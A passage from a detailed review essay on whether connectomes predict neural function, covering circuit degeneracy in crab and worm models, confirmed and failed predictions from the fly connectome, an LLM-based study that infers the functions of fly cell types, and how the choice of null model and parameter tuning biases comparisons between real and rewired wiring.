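These circuits had surprisingly little in common. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in the living animal. Since a strength of zero means no connection, some working circuits lacked connections that others had. Narrowing the definition of the rhythm made little difference. The team picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and searched for others within 10 per cent of each on every feature. They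 found 534, 633 and 207 respectively, and most synapses in each group still varied over the whole range.

The simulation also showed that circuits with identical synapses but different cells could produce very different activity. In one, LP fired steadily while the other neurons were silent. In others, PY burst only on every second cycle or fired before LP. Another produced the bursts in the normal order. This is worrying for anyone hoping to read activity from a connectome, because even a connectome that gave the exact sign and strength of every synapse would have been the same for all of these circuits.

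Two circuits had exactly the same synapses, but LP fired before PY in one, which is the normal order, and PY fired before LP in the other. The pacemaker inhibits other cells through fast and slow synapses. In both circuits, the slow synapse onto LP was strong and the fast one weak, while the reverse was true for PY. This favours PY recovering first, but doesn't determine the order. Someone with only the wiring of the circuit in which PY fired first could easily have accepted it as a complete explanation.

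### How far degeneracy goes

*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that degeneracy generally arises because a circuit has many more parameters than its output has features. Prinz and colleagues' model has 31 parameters, with eight membrane conductances for each of its three neurons and one parameter for each of its seven synapses. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* estimated which values of 31 such parameters are compatible with the crab's rhythm. If the rhythm has 15 features, the parameters can generally be changed slightly in at least 16 independent ways without altering any of those features.

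Some parameters can vary more freely than others, as the weak synapse from LP to PY shows. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* studied a version of the circuit in which each cell also has a current that neuromodulators control. Its rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own conductances. This is a problem for connectomics because a connectome contains far more information about synapses than about those conductances. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 parameters covered more than 94 per cent of the allowed range across simulated circuits with closely matched timing.

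These results all come from models, and real animals might use only a small part of the range. Nowotny and Rabinovich took up this objection in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioning whether a database of simulations can settle how nature builds circuits. Prinz and colleagues did have some evidence from animals: earlier measurements had found that conductances in the same neuron differed severalfold between individuals. They also acknowledged that their test may have been too easy. A real circuit has to work under many neuromodulators, and some of the 452,516 circuits would probably fail if they had to respond to each neuromodulator as the animal does.

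Degenerate circuits that produce the same rhythm under normal conditions may respond differently when disturbed, which suggests a way to tell them apart. In an example from *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, injecting current into a rhythmic network shifts the timing of its bursts, and the size of the shift can reveal how strongly two neurons connect.

### How chemical signals change the worm's circuits

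The worm also has neuromodulators, and biologists can map their possible targets by looking up which cells make a chemical signal and which make a receptor for it. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* did this for the monoamines and some of the neuropeptides, using data on gene activity. The monoamine network is star-shaped, with a few hubs that broadcast to many other cells. Like the neuropeptide map by Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, this map shows which cells a signal could affect, but not when cells release the signal or what effect it has.

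Biologists can find out more by recording neurons while the worm moves. MIT News described one such study, which related the activity of the worm's neurons to nearly all of its basic behaviours, including movement and feeding. In 2026 the same laboratory published *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Kramer, Wan and colleagues), a study of how worms find their way by smell. It examined the moments when a worm backs up for a few seconds, bends its head to one side and sets off in a new direction. These turns put the worms on a good course more often than when the team paired each worm's starting direction with the angle of a randomly chosen turn. Biologists had previously assumed that the new direction was random.

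They then recorded 32 freely moving worms, identifying an average of 102 neurons in each. Some neurons related differently to head movements depending on whether the worm was moving forward or backward. The activity of the SAA neurons rises and falls as the head swings from side to side, and these swings in activity grow much larger when the worm reverses, whereas those of the SMB neurons shrink. The RMDD neurons reverse their pattern, so a head bend that goes with high activity during forward movement goes with low activity during backward movement. The evidence for RMDD is weaker, because its activity clearly followed head bending in only 10 per cent of recordings. A worm doesn't rewire itself in the few seconds it takes to change direction, so these changes must come from different signals running through the same wiring or from neuromodulators acting on the cells.

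One of the neuromodulators involved is tyramine, which is released by RIM, a neuron that is active when the worm moves backward. Kramer and colleagues tested more than 50 mutants and found that worms that cannot make tyramine, because their *tdc-1* gene is defective, were poor at approaching pleasant odours and avoiding unpleasant ones. Restoring the gene in RIM alone made the worms navigate normally again. In recordings of 17 mutants, the neurons SIAV, AUA and RME showed almost none of their usual changes in activity when the worm switched between moving forward and backward, while some of the best-known neurons for forward movement stayed largely normal.

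RIM has no direct synapse onto RME but may still influence it. *Role of tyramine in calcium dynamics of GABAergic neurons and escape behavior* found that tyramine lowers RME's activity during backward movement through a receptor called SER-2, and suggests that the tyramine drifts over from RIM, which is nearby. A synaptic map would miss this influence, and although a receptor map would include it, it would also include many others that had no clear effect, since most of the neurons with tyramine receptors did not change significantly in Kramer and colleagues' mutants. Because those mutants had lacked tyramine all their lives, some of the differences may have arisen during development rather than from the absence of tyramine during the turn.

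### Many mechanisms for one salt-seeking circuit

*Connecting a Connectome to Behavior* (Izquierdo and Beer, 2013) tested whether knowing a circuit's behaviour as well as its wiring is enough to determine how it works. The study looked at one of the worm's ways of finding salt, which is found with the bacteria it eats. As the worm crawls, it sweeps its head from side to side and gradually curves towards the side where it tastes more salt.

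To decide which neurons to include, the team searched the connectome for routes from ASE, the main pair of salt-sensing neurons, to SMB, a group of motor neurons in the neck. With no limit on route length, the search returned 88 per cent of the worm's neurons. Limiting routes to three steps reduced this to 23 neurons. The team also dropped connections with only one contact, which left a small circuit with two pairs of interneurons, AIY and AIZ. Earlier experiments had implicated both pairs in this behaviour, but the team had not used that fact in the search.

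The model still had 20 unknown numbers, which the team set using an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm started with 60 random sets of values, simulated a worm with each, and produced each new generation by varying the more successful sets. A worm's score was close to 1 if it reached the salt quickly and 0 if it got no closer on average. The team ran the search 100 times, for 300 generations each. Seventeen searches failed to produce an efficient worm, and 27 produced one with a score of at least 0.75.

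The 27 simulated worms behaved much alike, but their parameters varied widely, and so did the roles of individual neurons. Of their 54 AIY cells, 26 responded in opposite ways to a rise and a fall in salt. Twelve responded the same way to both, ten responded only to rises or only to falls, and six did not respond. A biologist who recorded AIY in one of these worms could have drawn the wrong conclusion about what AIY does in another with the same wiring.

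Other parts of the mechanism were the same in every successful worm. All 54 AIZ cells responded in opposite ways to rises and falls in salt. In most of the circuits, this depended heavily on the gap junction between the two AIZ cells, through which each cell receives information that its own AIY partner lacks. The motor neurons always made the worm bend less when salt rose and more when it fell, so the worm veered towards whichever side its head was on when the salt increased. *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit* (Izquierdo, Williams and Beer, 2015) later found that information about salt takes much the same path through all these circuits, despite their different parameters. Wiring and behaviour together may therefore be enough to infer the outline of a computation, but not how individual cells contribute to it.

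Izquierdo and Beer proposed experiments to narrow the possibilities. If the behaviour depends on only one AIY cell, killing that cell should ruin it and killing the other should have no effect. If the two cells respond to different ranges of salt change, killing either should harm the behaviour, but to a different degree. If both cover the full range, the harm should be similar whichever cell is killed. Biologists had already killed both AIY cells together, but that experiment cannot distinguish the three cases. Killing either AIZ cell should harm the behaviour in all three.

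The real worm's salt-seeking circuit is probably larger than the modelled one. Dropping the two-contact requirement adds 13 neurons to the model, and more neurons would probably make solutions possible beyond the 27 found. The simulated body was also very simple, a moving point with a built-in side-to-side rhythm, and more realistic physics might rule out some of the 27.

### How many neurons must one record?

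Killing cells one at a time is slow, and biologists can often record only some of a circuit's neurons. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) shows when a connectome and recordings of some neurons are enough to predict the activity of the rest. It uses two simulated networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher stands for the animal, and all its parameters are known. The student is the scientist's model, which has the teacher's exact connectome but not the properties of its cells, such as their gain (how steeply a cell's output rises with its input) and bias (a constant that shifts the point at which a cell starts to respond).

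The gains alone can change what a circuit does. In the two-neuron example, the effective inhibition is the connectome weight times the sending cell's gain. With a weight of 0.5, the pair settles when the gain is 1 and acts as a switch when the gain is 3. Even when the connectome is known, a network of 300 neurons has 600 unknown numbers, a gain and a bias for each.

Training the student to perform the same task as the teacher is often not enough to find those 600 numbers, Beiran reported in a talk about this work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. Two networks can have the same connectome and perform the same task with different internal activity. Izquierdo and Beer found this degeneracy in their small circuit, but here it occurs even though the strength of every connection is given.

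Recordings can remove the ambiguity. When Beiran and Litwin-Kumar fitted the student to the activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it also predicted the activity of the neurons they had left out, well above chance. They tested this on several teachers, including two built from fly connectomes, one of a circuit that controls movement in the larva and one of the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing. A student fitted to the same kind of recordings without the connectome did not predict the unrecorded neurons.

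The number of neurons one has to record depends on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not its size. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns needed to describe the neurons' joint activity. If the activity of each of 1,000 neurons is a mixture of the same three time courses, the network's activity has three dimensions, and recording a few well-chosen neurons can reveal all three time courses. A network of 2,000 neurons with the same three time courses would need no more recordings. The connectome helps determine how each unrecorded neuron combines the time courses, because it specifies which signals reach that neuron and with what weight. The theory also identifies which neurons to record to improve the predictions most.

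This is encouraging for large brains, where recording every neuron is not feasible. But an animal that does many different things probably has higher-dimensional activity than one performing a single task, which would require more recordings. Unlike any model of a real animal, the student also has the advantage of equations in the same form as the teacher's and a connectome without errors or missing signals.

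Lappalainen and colleagues fitted their model of the fly's visual system to a task rather than to recordings, so according to this theory its internal activity could easily have been wrong.

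## When has wiring predicted function correctly?

Most neurons in the simulated visual system responded to light and motion as real fly neurons do. Biologists have made several other correct inferences from the fly's wiring, many of them since 2024, when a large collaboration published a map of the whole brain of an adult female. That brain contains about 140,000 neurons of roughly 9,000 cell types. Kyllmann and Keesey list newer maps, one of a female and one of a male, that join the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Biologists can use these maps to trace a signal from the eye to the motor neurons of the legs.

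### A ring that stores a direction

EPG neurons track the direction the fly is facing. Their fibres meet in a ring-shaped region in the middle of the brain, where each neuron occupies its own slice. At any moment, the neurons in one part of the ring are active and the others are nearly silent. This bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns and stays in place when the fly stands still, even in the dark.

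A small model shows why a ring is suited to this. Suppose that eight neurons sit at 45-degree steps around a ring, that each receives a steady outside input of 1, and that the weight between two neurons depends only on the angle Δ between them:

W(Δ) = 0.5 cos Δ − 0.125

Each neuron then excites itself and its nearest neighbours and inhibits those further away. According to the rate equation with the threshold response curve, activity can settle into a bump in which one neuron has an activity of 3.3, the two beside it have 2.3 and the other five are silent. The bump can sit around any of the eight neurons, because they all have the same pattern of connections, and with these particular weights it can also rest anywhere in between. Its position therefore stores an angle. To update the angle when the fly turns, other neurons must push the bump around the ring. The fly has two sets of cells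 that do this, which receive signals about turning and connect each part of the ring to the next, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

Someone who found such a ring in a connectome could reasonably guess that it stores a direction, but not how precisely. If the factor in front of the cosine were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the bump could rest only at the eight positions centred on a neuron, and the ring would fail to record small turns.

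Nobody had to infer the ring's function from its wiring. Theorists had proposed similar rings in the 1990s to explain cells in the rat brain that track the direction of the head. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported the moving bump of activity in flies in 2015, before anyone had traced the ring synapse by synapse. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, points out that the best-known structural explanations in the fly, including those for heading and motion, all came after physiologists had identified the function. It is easier to see why a circuit suits a known function than to work out an unknown function from the circuit.

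The wiring has been more informative about what the ring receives. In *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024) traced the neurons that carry visual signals to the ring through three relays. In one channel, each cell of the second relay collects signals from a single horizontal position in the fly's view, at any height. A vertical stripe would activate all of the cell's inputs at once, which helps explain why stripes affect the bump so strongly. Other channels start at the upper edge of the eye, where cells detect the polarisation of skylight, a cue that many insects use to navigate. The team confirmed some of its predictions about these channels with recordings.

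### A simulation trained to see motion

Lappalainen and colleagues simulated a circuit that physiologists had studied for decades, so they could check the simulation against many published recordings. The measured wiring of 64 cell types left 734 of the simulation's parameters unknown. The team set these by training the simulation on clips from an animated film to estimate optic flow, which is the speed and direction of motion in each part of the image.

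A second, smaller network converted the activity of the simulated neurons into an estimate of the motion. The team gave this network only the activity at the present moment, so the comparison with the recent past had to happen in the simulated fly neurons. During training, a program repeatedly adjusted the unknown values to reduce the error. The team repeated the training to obtain 50 models with the same wiring but different values.

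They then showed the models the flashes and moving edges that physiologists had shown to flies, and compared the responses with recordings from 26 studies. Many neurons in the fly's visual system respond mainly to increases in light or mainly to decreases. Physiologists had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The model that performed best on the task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that the cell types T4 and T5 respond to the direction of motion, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones, and that the cells providing their input do not. In the models that did best, T4 received fast excitation from one point in the image and delayed inhibition from a point beside it, as in the real fly.

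However, the researchers supplied the task rather than learning from the wiring that this circuit detects motion. When they kept the wiring but gave the unknown quantities random values instead of training them, the models still predicted each cell's preference for light or dark well, but predicted its preferred direction of motion badly. The preference for light or dark probably depends mostly on signs, because each inhibitory step between the eye and a cell reverses the response. The team could predict this preference without synapse counts as long as they had the signs, but they needed both the counts and the training to predict which direction a cell prefers.

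Even together, the wiring and the task left the function of some cell types ambiguous. In the fly, T4c, a subtype of T4, responds to upward motion. T4c preferred upward motion in some of the 50 models, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The average task errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group did best, but its error was only 0.4 per cent lower than that of the downward group, a narrow margin for choosing a mechanism. In the downward models, two of the cell types that inhibit T4 had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. A single recording of T4c would rule out these models and so correct the predictions for the other two cell types. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar derived the general result that a few recordings can determine the activity of many unrecorded neurons.

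Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that sparse wiring had helped, and tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each network as if it were an animal, copied its connections but not its weights into a second network, and trained the second network on the same task. The activity of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85 when the networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80 per cent. Denser wiring has more unknown weights, which generally leaves more ways to perform the task. When the second network was also given a rough estimate of each weight, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. The fly model falls between having only the connections and having rough weights too, because synapse counts gave it the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types but no absolute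 strengths.

### Simulating the whole brain

Also in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the entire fly brain without training the model on any task. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a standard simplification. Each incoming signal raises or lowers a neuron's voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value between signals, and the neuron fires and resets when its voltage crosses a threshold. They made the size of each signal's effect proportional to the number of synapses between the two neurons, and used the predicted transmitter to determine whether the signal raised or lowered the voltage.

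The team tested the simulation on feeding and grooming. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube through which it feeds. When the team switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly identified neurons that respond to tastes and that a fly needs to start feeding. They also switched on simulated neurons in the feeding region to predict which ones would activate the motor neurons of the proboscis, and confirmed predictions by activating the same cells with light in living flies. For grooming, they switched on the simulated touch-sensing neurons of the antennae, which activated a small set of neurons that biologists already knew to control antennal grooming.

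This is surprising after the failure of the worm simulation, which also combined a connectome with assumed strengths. One likely reason is that the fly team asked an easier question. They mostly wanted to know which neurons would respond, while the worm team's R² also depended on how strongly each one responded. The fly team also studied pathways whose two ends biologists already understood, as Chalfie and colleagues had done with the worm's touch circuit. Kyllmann and Keesey warn that errors in the predicted transmitters carry over into such a simulation, and that it can only make predictions about groups of cells because its neurons are so simple.

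Kyllmann and Keesey describe a later, more unexpected prediction from a simulation of the nerve cord. Biologists knew that activating DNg100, a neuron that runs from the brain to the cord, makes a fly walk. In the simulation, researchers traced the leg rhythm to a circuit of only three neurons. The simulation then predicted that another neuron from the brain, DNb08, would also produce rhythmic leg movements, which nobody had tested. When the researchers activated DNb08 in real flies, the legs moved rhythmically, in a pattern different from walking.

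### Cells that detect the orientation of an edge

Seung tried to predict, without simulation, the function of cell types that no physiologist had recorded. Three of these types, together called Dm3, lie in the optic lobe, the part of the brain behind each eye. Their strongest input comes from a type called Tm1, which has one cell for each facet of the compound eye. Earlier recordings had shown that a Tm1 cell responds mainly to light at a single facet. Seung could therefore map which facets supply each of 1,273 Dm3 cells, and through how many synapses.

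The marked areas were typically about four times as long as they were wide, and each of the three Dm3 types had its own orientation. A typical cell received strong input from three facets in a straight line. If each facet contributes 1 when a dark bar covers it, a bar along the line gives the cell an input of 3, and a bar across it gives 1. Seung predicted that each type responds best to edges or bars at its own orientation. Three other types, called TmY, have similarly elongated inputs at different angles. Each Dm3 type mainly contacts the TmY type whose inputs are at roughly a right angle to its own, and probably inhibits it, which should make the TmY cell more selective.

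The wiring was less informative about the cell types that receive input from the TmY types. LC15 receives input from all three, so it should respond to bars at any angle, and existing recordings showed that it does. LC10e receives input from only two. If each input contributes 1, LC10e responds to either orientation when its threshold is 0.5, but only to both together, as at a corner, when its threshold is 1.5. Connectomes do not record thresholds, so Seung could only speculate that LC10e detects corners.

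Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings have since confirmed the prediction for Dm3. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* found the same arrangement of Dm3 and TmY cells in the optic lobe of a male fly. A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Connectomic Modeling of Orientation Selectivity in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026), simulated the circuit with weights taken from the connectome. In the simulation, all six cell types preferred particular orientations, and the Dm3 responses closely resembled recordings from living flies.

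Seung's prediction is probably the clearest case of inferring function from wiring in the fly, but it used some physiology. Without the Tm1 recordings, a line of three contacts would have had no known meaning. Neuroscientists had also found orientation-detecting cells with similar inputs in the visual cortex of mammals decades earlier, so Seung knew what to look for.

### Checking many predictions together

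Individual successes do not show how often such predictions are right. In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) recorded visual responses from many fly cell types (43 in the published version, 91 in the preprint) and compared them with predictions from the connectome. The flies watched flickering random patterns in blue and ultraviolet light, which let the team work out where in the visual field, and when, light affected each cell.

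The connectome predicted orientation preferences accurately but did surprisingly badly on the size of the receptive field, the area of the visual field in which light affects a cell. *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025), a conference abstract on the same project, reports that the connectome also predicted preferences for direction and colour, and that the area over which a cell's branches spread did not predict the size of its receptive field.

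Seung's maps suggest one reason for this. A Dm3 cell spreads over many facets but receives strong input from only about three, so the spread of its branches exaggerates the area it responds to. But Seung had warned that a cell might also respond to light outside the area of its direct inputs if enough excitation reached it through other cells. Researchers at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, later followed signals through the network from the photoreceptors onward, and their preprint reports receptive fields consistent with recordings. The result for size may therefore depend on the prediction method.

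Currier and Clandinin also found that a cell's few strong inputs have a disproportionate influence on its responses. These inputs tend to respond more alike than expected by chance. Suppose a neuron receives 30 synapses from each of two cells and five from each of eight others. If the two strong inputs always agree, they contribute 60 units together, counting one unit per synapse. If the eight weak inputs are each as likely to excite as to inhibit at a given moment, they partly cancel and typically contribute about 14. The strong inputs then supply about four-fifths of the total, although they have only three-fifths of the synapses.

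This arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because Currier reports that a sum of the inputs weighted by their connections described the responses poorly. That is a problem for simulations such as Shiu and colleagues', which add up inputs in proportion to synapse counts. It may matter less for predicting only which neurons respond, because the strongest inputs will often determine that.

The preprint also claimed that a cell's responses predict its wiring better than its wiring predicts its responses. This is possible if cells with similar responses usually have similar wiring, while many cells with similar wiring respond differently. The claim is not in the abstract of the published version, so it is safer not to rely on it.

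### Inferring the function of every cell type

Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, used a large language model to try to predict the function of every cell type in the fly brain. They first had the model extract known functions from 1,966 papers. This produced 9,766 statements about function, but most used names that they could not match to a single cell type in the connectome. The rest covered 411 types, less than 5 per cent of all types.

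For each of the roughly 9,000 cell types, a program then listed its main inputs and outputs, the strength and sign of its connections, and the known functions of cells connected to it directly or through intermediate cells. The program left out any known function of the cell type itself. The language model used this list to describe what the cell type probably does.

To check the results, the researchers compared the descriptions of 488 cell types with what biologists had published about those types. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. A description was usually more similar to the published function of its own cell type than to those of other types, but the median difference was only 0.088 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Yin and Cardona acknowledge that two texts may score as similar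 because they concern the same general context, such as feeding, rather than because they agree about what the cell does.

The language model might have reproduced answers from papers in its training data. To test this, the researchers replaced every cell type's name with a dummy name but kept the wiring and the known functions of the other cells. The scores fell only slightly. In another test, they kept the name of the cell type in question but removed the other cells' known functions and disguised their names. In that test, 77 per cent of the scores fell, even though the model could now use the name to retrieve answers from that data.

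The descriptions became vague as well. The neuron CB0499 helps extend the proboscis during feeding, but without the known functions, the model described it as a decision gate that favours the left side and mentioned neither taste nor feeding. The model still identified T4a as a motion detector, most likely because T4a is famous. So most of what the model inferred about less famous cells came from the known functions of their neighbours, and the wiring showed which of those functions were relevant.

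One prediction has passed a stricter test. A day after the researchers used a language model to generate a set of descriptions, another team published experiments on a visual neuron called LoVPN. The model had described LoVPN as responding to visual objects only when competing senses are quiet, and had named one of the cells responsible. In the experiments, LoVPN responded more strongly to light after the team removed the fly's antennae, which detect odours, among other things. Silencing the cell the model had named also improved the flies' visual learning. The match is impressive, but this was the only suitable new paper the researchers found.

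The same team also asked the language model to summarize six larger circuits. In all six summaries, the first situation it described was a fly looking for food. That could be because foraging involves much of the brain, or because biologists have studied it so often.

### What the correct predictions had in common

Seung expects many investigations to start from wiring diagrams, with researchers making predictions first and recordings afterwards. Kyllmann and Keesey accept that this already happens, and describe several confirmed predictions besides those for Dm3 and DNb08. But they conclude that the connectome has rarely been enough by itself and is most useful when researchers alternate between wiring and experiments. They differ from Seung more about what counts as predicting function from structure than about the evidence.

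In each of these cases, researchers already knew the function of something close to the cells they were studying. Lappalainen and colleagues knew the task, Shiu and colleagues knew which neurons sense sugar and which move the proboscis, and Seung knew what Tm1 responds to. Yin and Cardona's controls come closest to measuring how much this prior knowledge matters. A connectome can extend knowledge from a few cells to many others, but none of this work shows that someone could infer function from wiring without already knowing some functions.

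The circuits were also well suited to prediction from wiring. Researchers had usable information about which connections excite and which inhibit. The visual system repeats almost the same circuit for every facet of the eye, so Lappalainen and colleagues could use one set of values for all the copies, and Seung could average over hundreds of cells. Neighbouring cells there also receive light from neighbouring points in the world, so the shape of a cell's input is a clue to the shape of what it detects. These advantages are all much weaker in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning, where experience also changes the strength of the synapses.

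Most of the correct predictions were qualitative, such as which orientation a cell prefers or which neurons a taste will activate. Researchers have had much less success predicting quantities, such as the size of a receptive field or the strength of a response. This limits what they can infer about computation, since a difference in threshold alone can determine whether LC10e detects corners.

The overall success rate is unknown, because researchers are more likely to publish confirmed predictions than failed ones, and Currier and Clandinin's comparison covers only the visual system. Even a correct prediction may not have depended on the circuit's particular wiring, since a rewired version might have led to the same prediction.

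## How can one show that the wiring itself produces a result?

A model built on a connectome can succeed for reasons that have little to do with which neuron connects to which. Its builders may have tuned the unmeasured parameters until it worked, or coarse properties of the network, such as how many connections each neuron has, may be enough. The usual check is to rewire the network and see whether the model still works, as Creamer and colleagues did when they shuffled the worm's connectome.

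### Swapping connections

The simplest null model places the same number of connections at random. Almost any real network looks unusual by comparison, because many properties of a network depend on how many connections each part has. In *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016) therefore prefer null models that keep each part's number of connections. They trace the idea to 1938, when Moreno and Jennings studied whom 26 children at a New York school wanted to eat with. Each child had named three others, so Moreno and Jennings compared the answers with seven hand-randomised networks in which every child again made three choices.

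Today a computer randomizes the wiring with edge swaps. It picks two connections, a → b and c → d, and exchanges their targets to get a → d and c → b. It skips any swap that would connect a neuron to itself or duplicate an existing connection. Every neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections, but after several swaps per connection, little of the original wiring remains. According to *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, this is the most widely used null model for networks.

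Suppose a network has four connections: A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C. Swapping the targets of A → B and C → D gives A → D and C → B. Each neuron still has one incoming and one outgoing connection. But the two separate pairs have become a single loop, A → D → C → B → A, and no two neurons still connect to each other in both directions.

This rewiring can change what the network computes. If every connection inhibits with a weight of 1.5 and every neuron has an outside input of 1, each of the original pairs is a switch, and the two switches together have four stable states. The loop has only two, one with A and C active and one with B and D active, so it stores one choice instead of two. Connection counts cannot explain the difference because they are the same in both networks.

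A swap must also assign weights to the new connections. For example, if A → B has ten synapses and the other connections have one, a swap in which weights move with their senders cuts B's input from ten synapses to one and raises D's from one to ten. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) measured this side effect by rearranging the weights without changing the wiring. One common procedure changed the model's error by 0.067, and another by only 0.005.

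### The choice of null model can decide the verdict

Swapping edges in a real connectome changes many of its properties at once. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, trained a network with a male fly's wiring to add two numbers, and separately trained rewired versions on the same task. The network with the real wiring got 92.8 per cent of new sums right, against 67.9 per cent for the rewired networks. Something beyond connection counts evidently helped, but it is hard to say what, because the swaps had cut the share of connections that run in both directions from 29.9 to 0.5 per cent and had shortened the average route from sensory neurons to output neurons from 2.55 steps to 1.38.

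Rewiring can also help a network by creating shorter routes. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, let simulated flies that searched for food by smell evolve for 600 generations. By the end, flies with rewired brains outperformed those with a simplified version of the real wiring. In the real wiring, only 0.012 per cent of the smell neurons' output goes straight to the neurons that command movement, but edge swaps raised this to about 10.6 per cent. When Park kept all connections from sensory neurons and onto those command neurons, and rewired only the rest, the average difference in performance became negligible. Adding such shortcuts to the real wiring improved its performance in all ten repeats.

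A null model can also ignore how much wire long connections need. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) found that the fly's wiring recognised shapes with 64 per cent accuracy. Freely rewired networks reached 70 per cent but needed far more wire. The real wiring did better than networks with the same distribution of connection lengths, which the researchers take as a sign of efficiency. But it did worse than networks that used the same total length of wire for fewer, longer connections.

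### Which wiring were the parameters tuned for?

Even a good null model misleads if the rewired network has to use parameters that suit the original. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found an example in the fly visual model. When training started from values already trained on the real wiring, the real network had an error of 0.514 after five steps and a random one had 0.698. When both started from the same untrained values, the gap disappeared. Five steps are too few to show how well either network would eventually learn. Dhiman also found no advantage for the real wiring over edge-swapped networks, but these had only about one swap for every six connections, which left at least two-thirds of the original connections in place.

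Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, examined the problem more systematically, by comparing three ways of choosing the parameters:

- **Shared tuning** finds settings at which the model with the real wiring works, and reuses them for the rewired networks. Liu describes this as current practice.
- **Separate tuning** finds the best settings for each wiring on its own.
- **Constrained tuning** also treats each wiring on its own, but allows only settings that agree with measurements from the animal.

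Shared tuning favours the real wiring even when wiring makes no difference. If a separate coin toss decided whether each wiring passed a test at each setting, then out of 100 settings, both wirings would pass at about 25, only the real one at about 25, only the rewired one at about 25, and neither at about 25. A researcher who kept only the settings at which the real wiring passed would have about 50 left. The real wiring would pass at all of them and the rewired one at only half, because the researcher would have discarded the settings at which only the rewired one passed.

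If the scores follow a bell curve and the researcher selects on the score itself, the size of this false advantage is

bias = σ (1 − ρ) λ

Here σ is the spread of the scores across settings, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ grows as the researcher keeps fewer settings. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, keeping half the settings creates a false advantage of 0.04, and keeping a tenth creates one of 0.09. Liu also measured the bias directly, by labelling one rewired network "real" and comparing it with others of the same kind. The false advantage was about 0.016 in a model of the fly's learning centre. In a model of its head-direction circuit, where fewer settings passed, it was 0.09 for one kind of rewiring and 0.18 for another.

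The fly visual model is an even clearer case. Liu rotated its wiring by 180 degrees, which gives a network that can do the same task almost as well, since it only has to treat the image as rotated. The real network's typical error was 5.25, and Liu calculated that the rotated one could come within about 0.07 of that. With the real network's parameters, however, the rotated network had an error of 7.01, worse than predicting no motion at all (5.77) and worse than a network with scrambled synapse counts (5.74). Retraining for 2,000 or even 20,000 steps did not correct this ranking.

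Separate tuning avoids this bias because both wirings get the same number of tries. But the best settings it finds may not occur in any fly, which is the reason for constrained tuning.

### A result that changes sign

Liu applied these comparisons to two other fly circuits. One was the mushroom body, where about 5,200 neurons called Kenyon cells represent odours and contact output neurons that promote approach or avoidance. The fly learns when an odour comes with reward or punishment, because dopamine neurons then weaken the contacts of the active Kenyon cells. Liu's model learned 60 odours in a row, each paired with reward or punishment, and its score was the share it still got right at the end. The other circuit was the ring that stores the fly's heading, which Liu scored by how well its bump of activity kept its position in darkness.

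The table gives the real wiring's score minus the rewired network's score.

| Feature that the rewiring destroys | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Constrained tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of reward and punishment dopamine | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Layout of the head-direction circuit | +0.72 | about +0.6 | no suitable measurements |
| Outputs specific to each Kenyon-cell subtype | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

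The first two features helped under every comparison that Liu could make. With the real layout, the head-direction circuit kept its bump at 42 per cent of the 400 settings, while fully rewired circuits never did. But Liu varied only six parameters, most of them shared by many neurons. Liu acknowledges, citing *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), that shuffled wiring can hold a heading, though not on a ring, if each neuron's gain is trained separately.

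The Kenyon-cell result depends on one unmeasured parameter, the share of active cells that belong to a subtype called α′β′. In this model, the outputs of α′β′ cells help less with the task than those of other subtypes, so the real wiring performs worse as their share rises. Shuffling assigns outputs without regard to subtype, so the share hardly affects the shuffled networks. As the share rises, the real wiring therefore goes from outperforming the shuffled networks to underperforming them.

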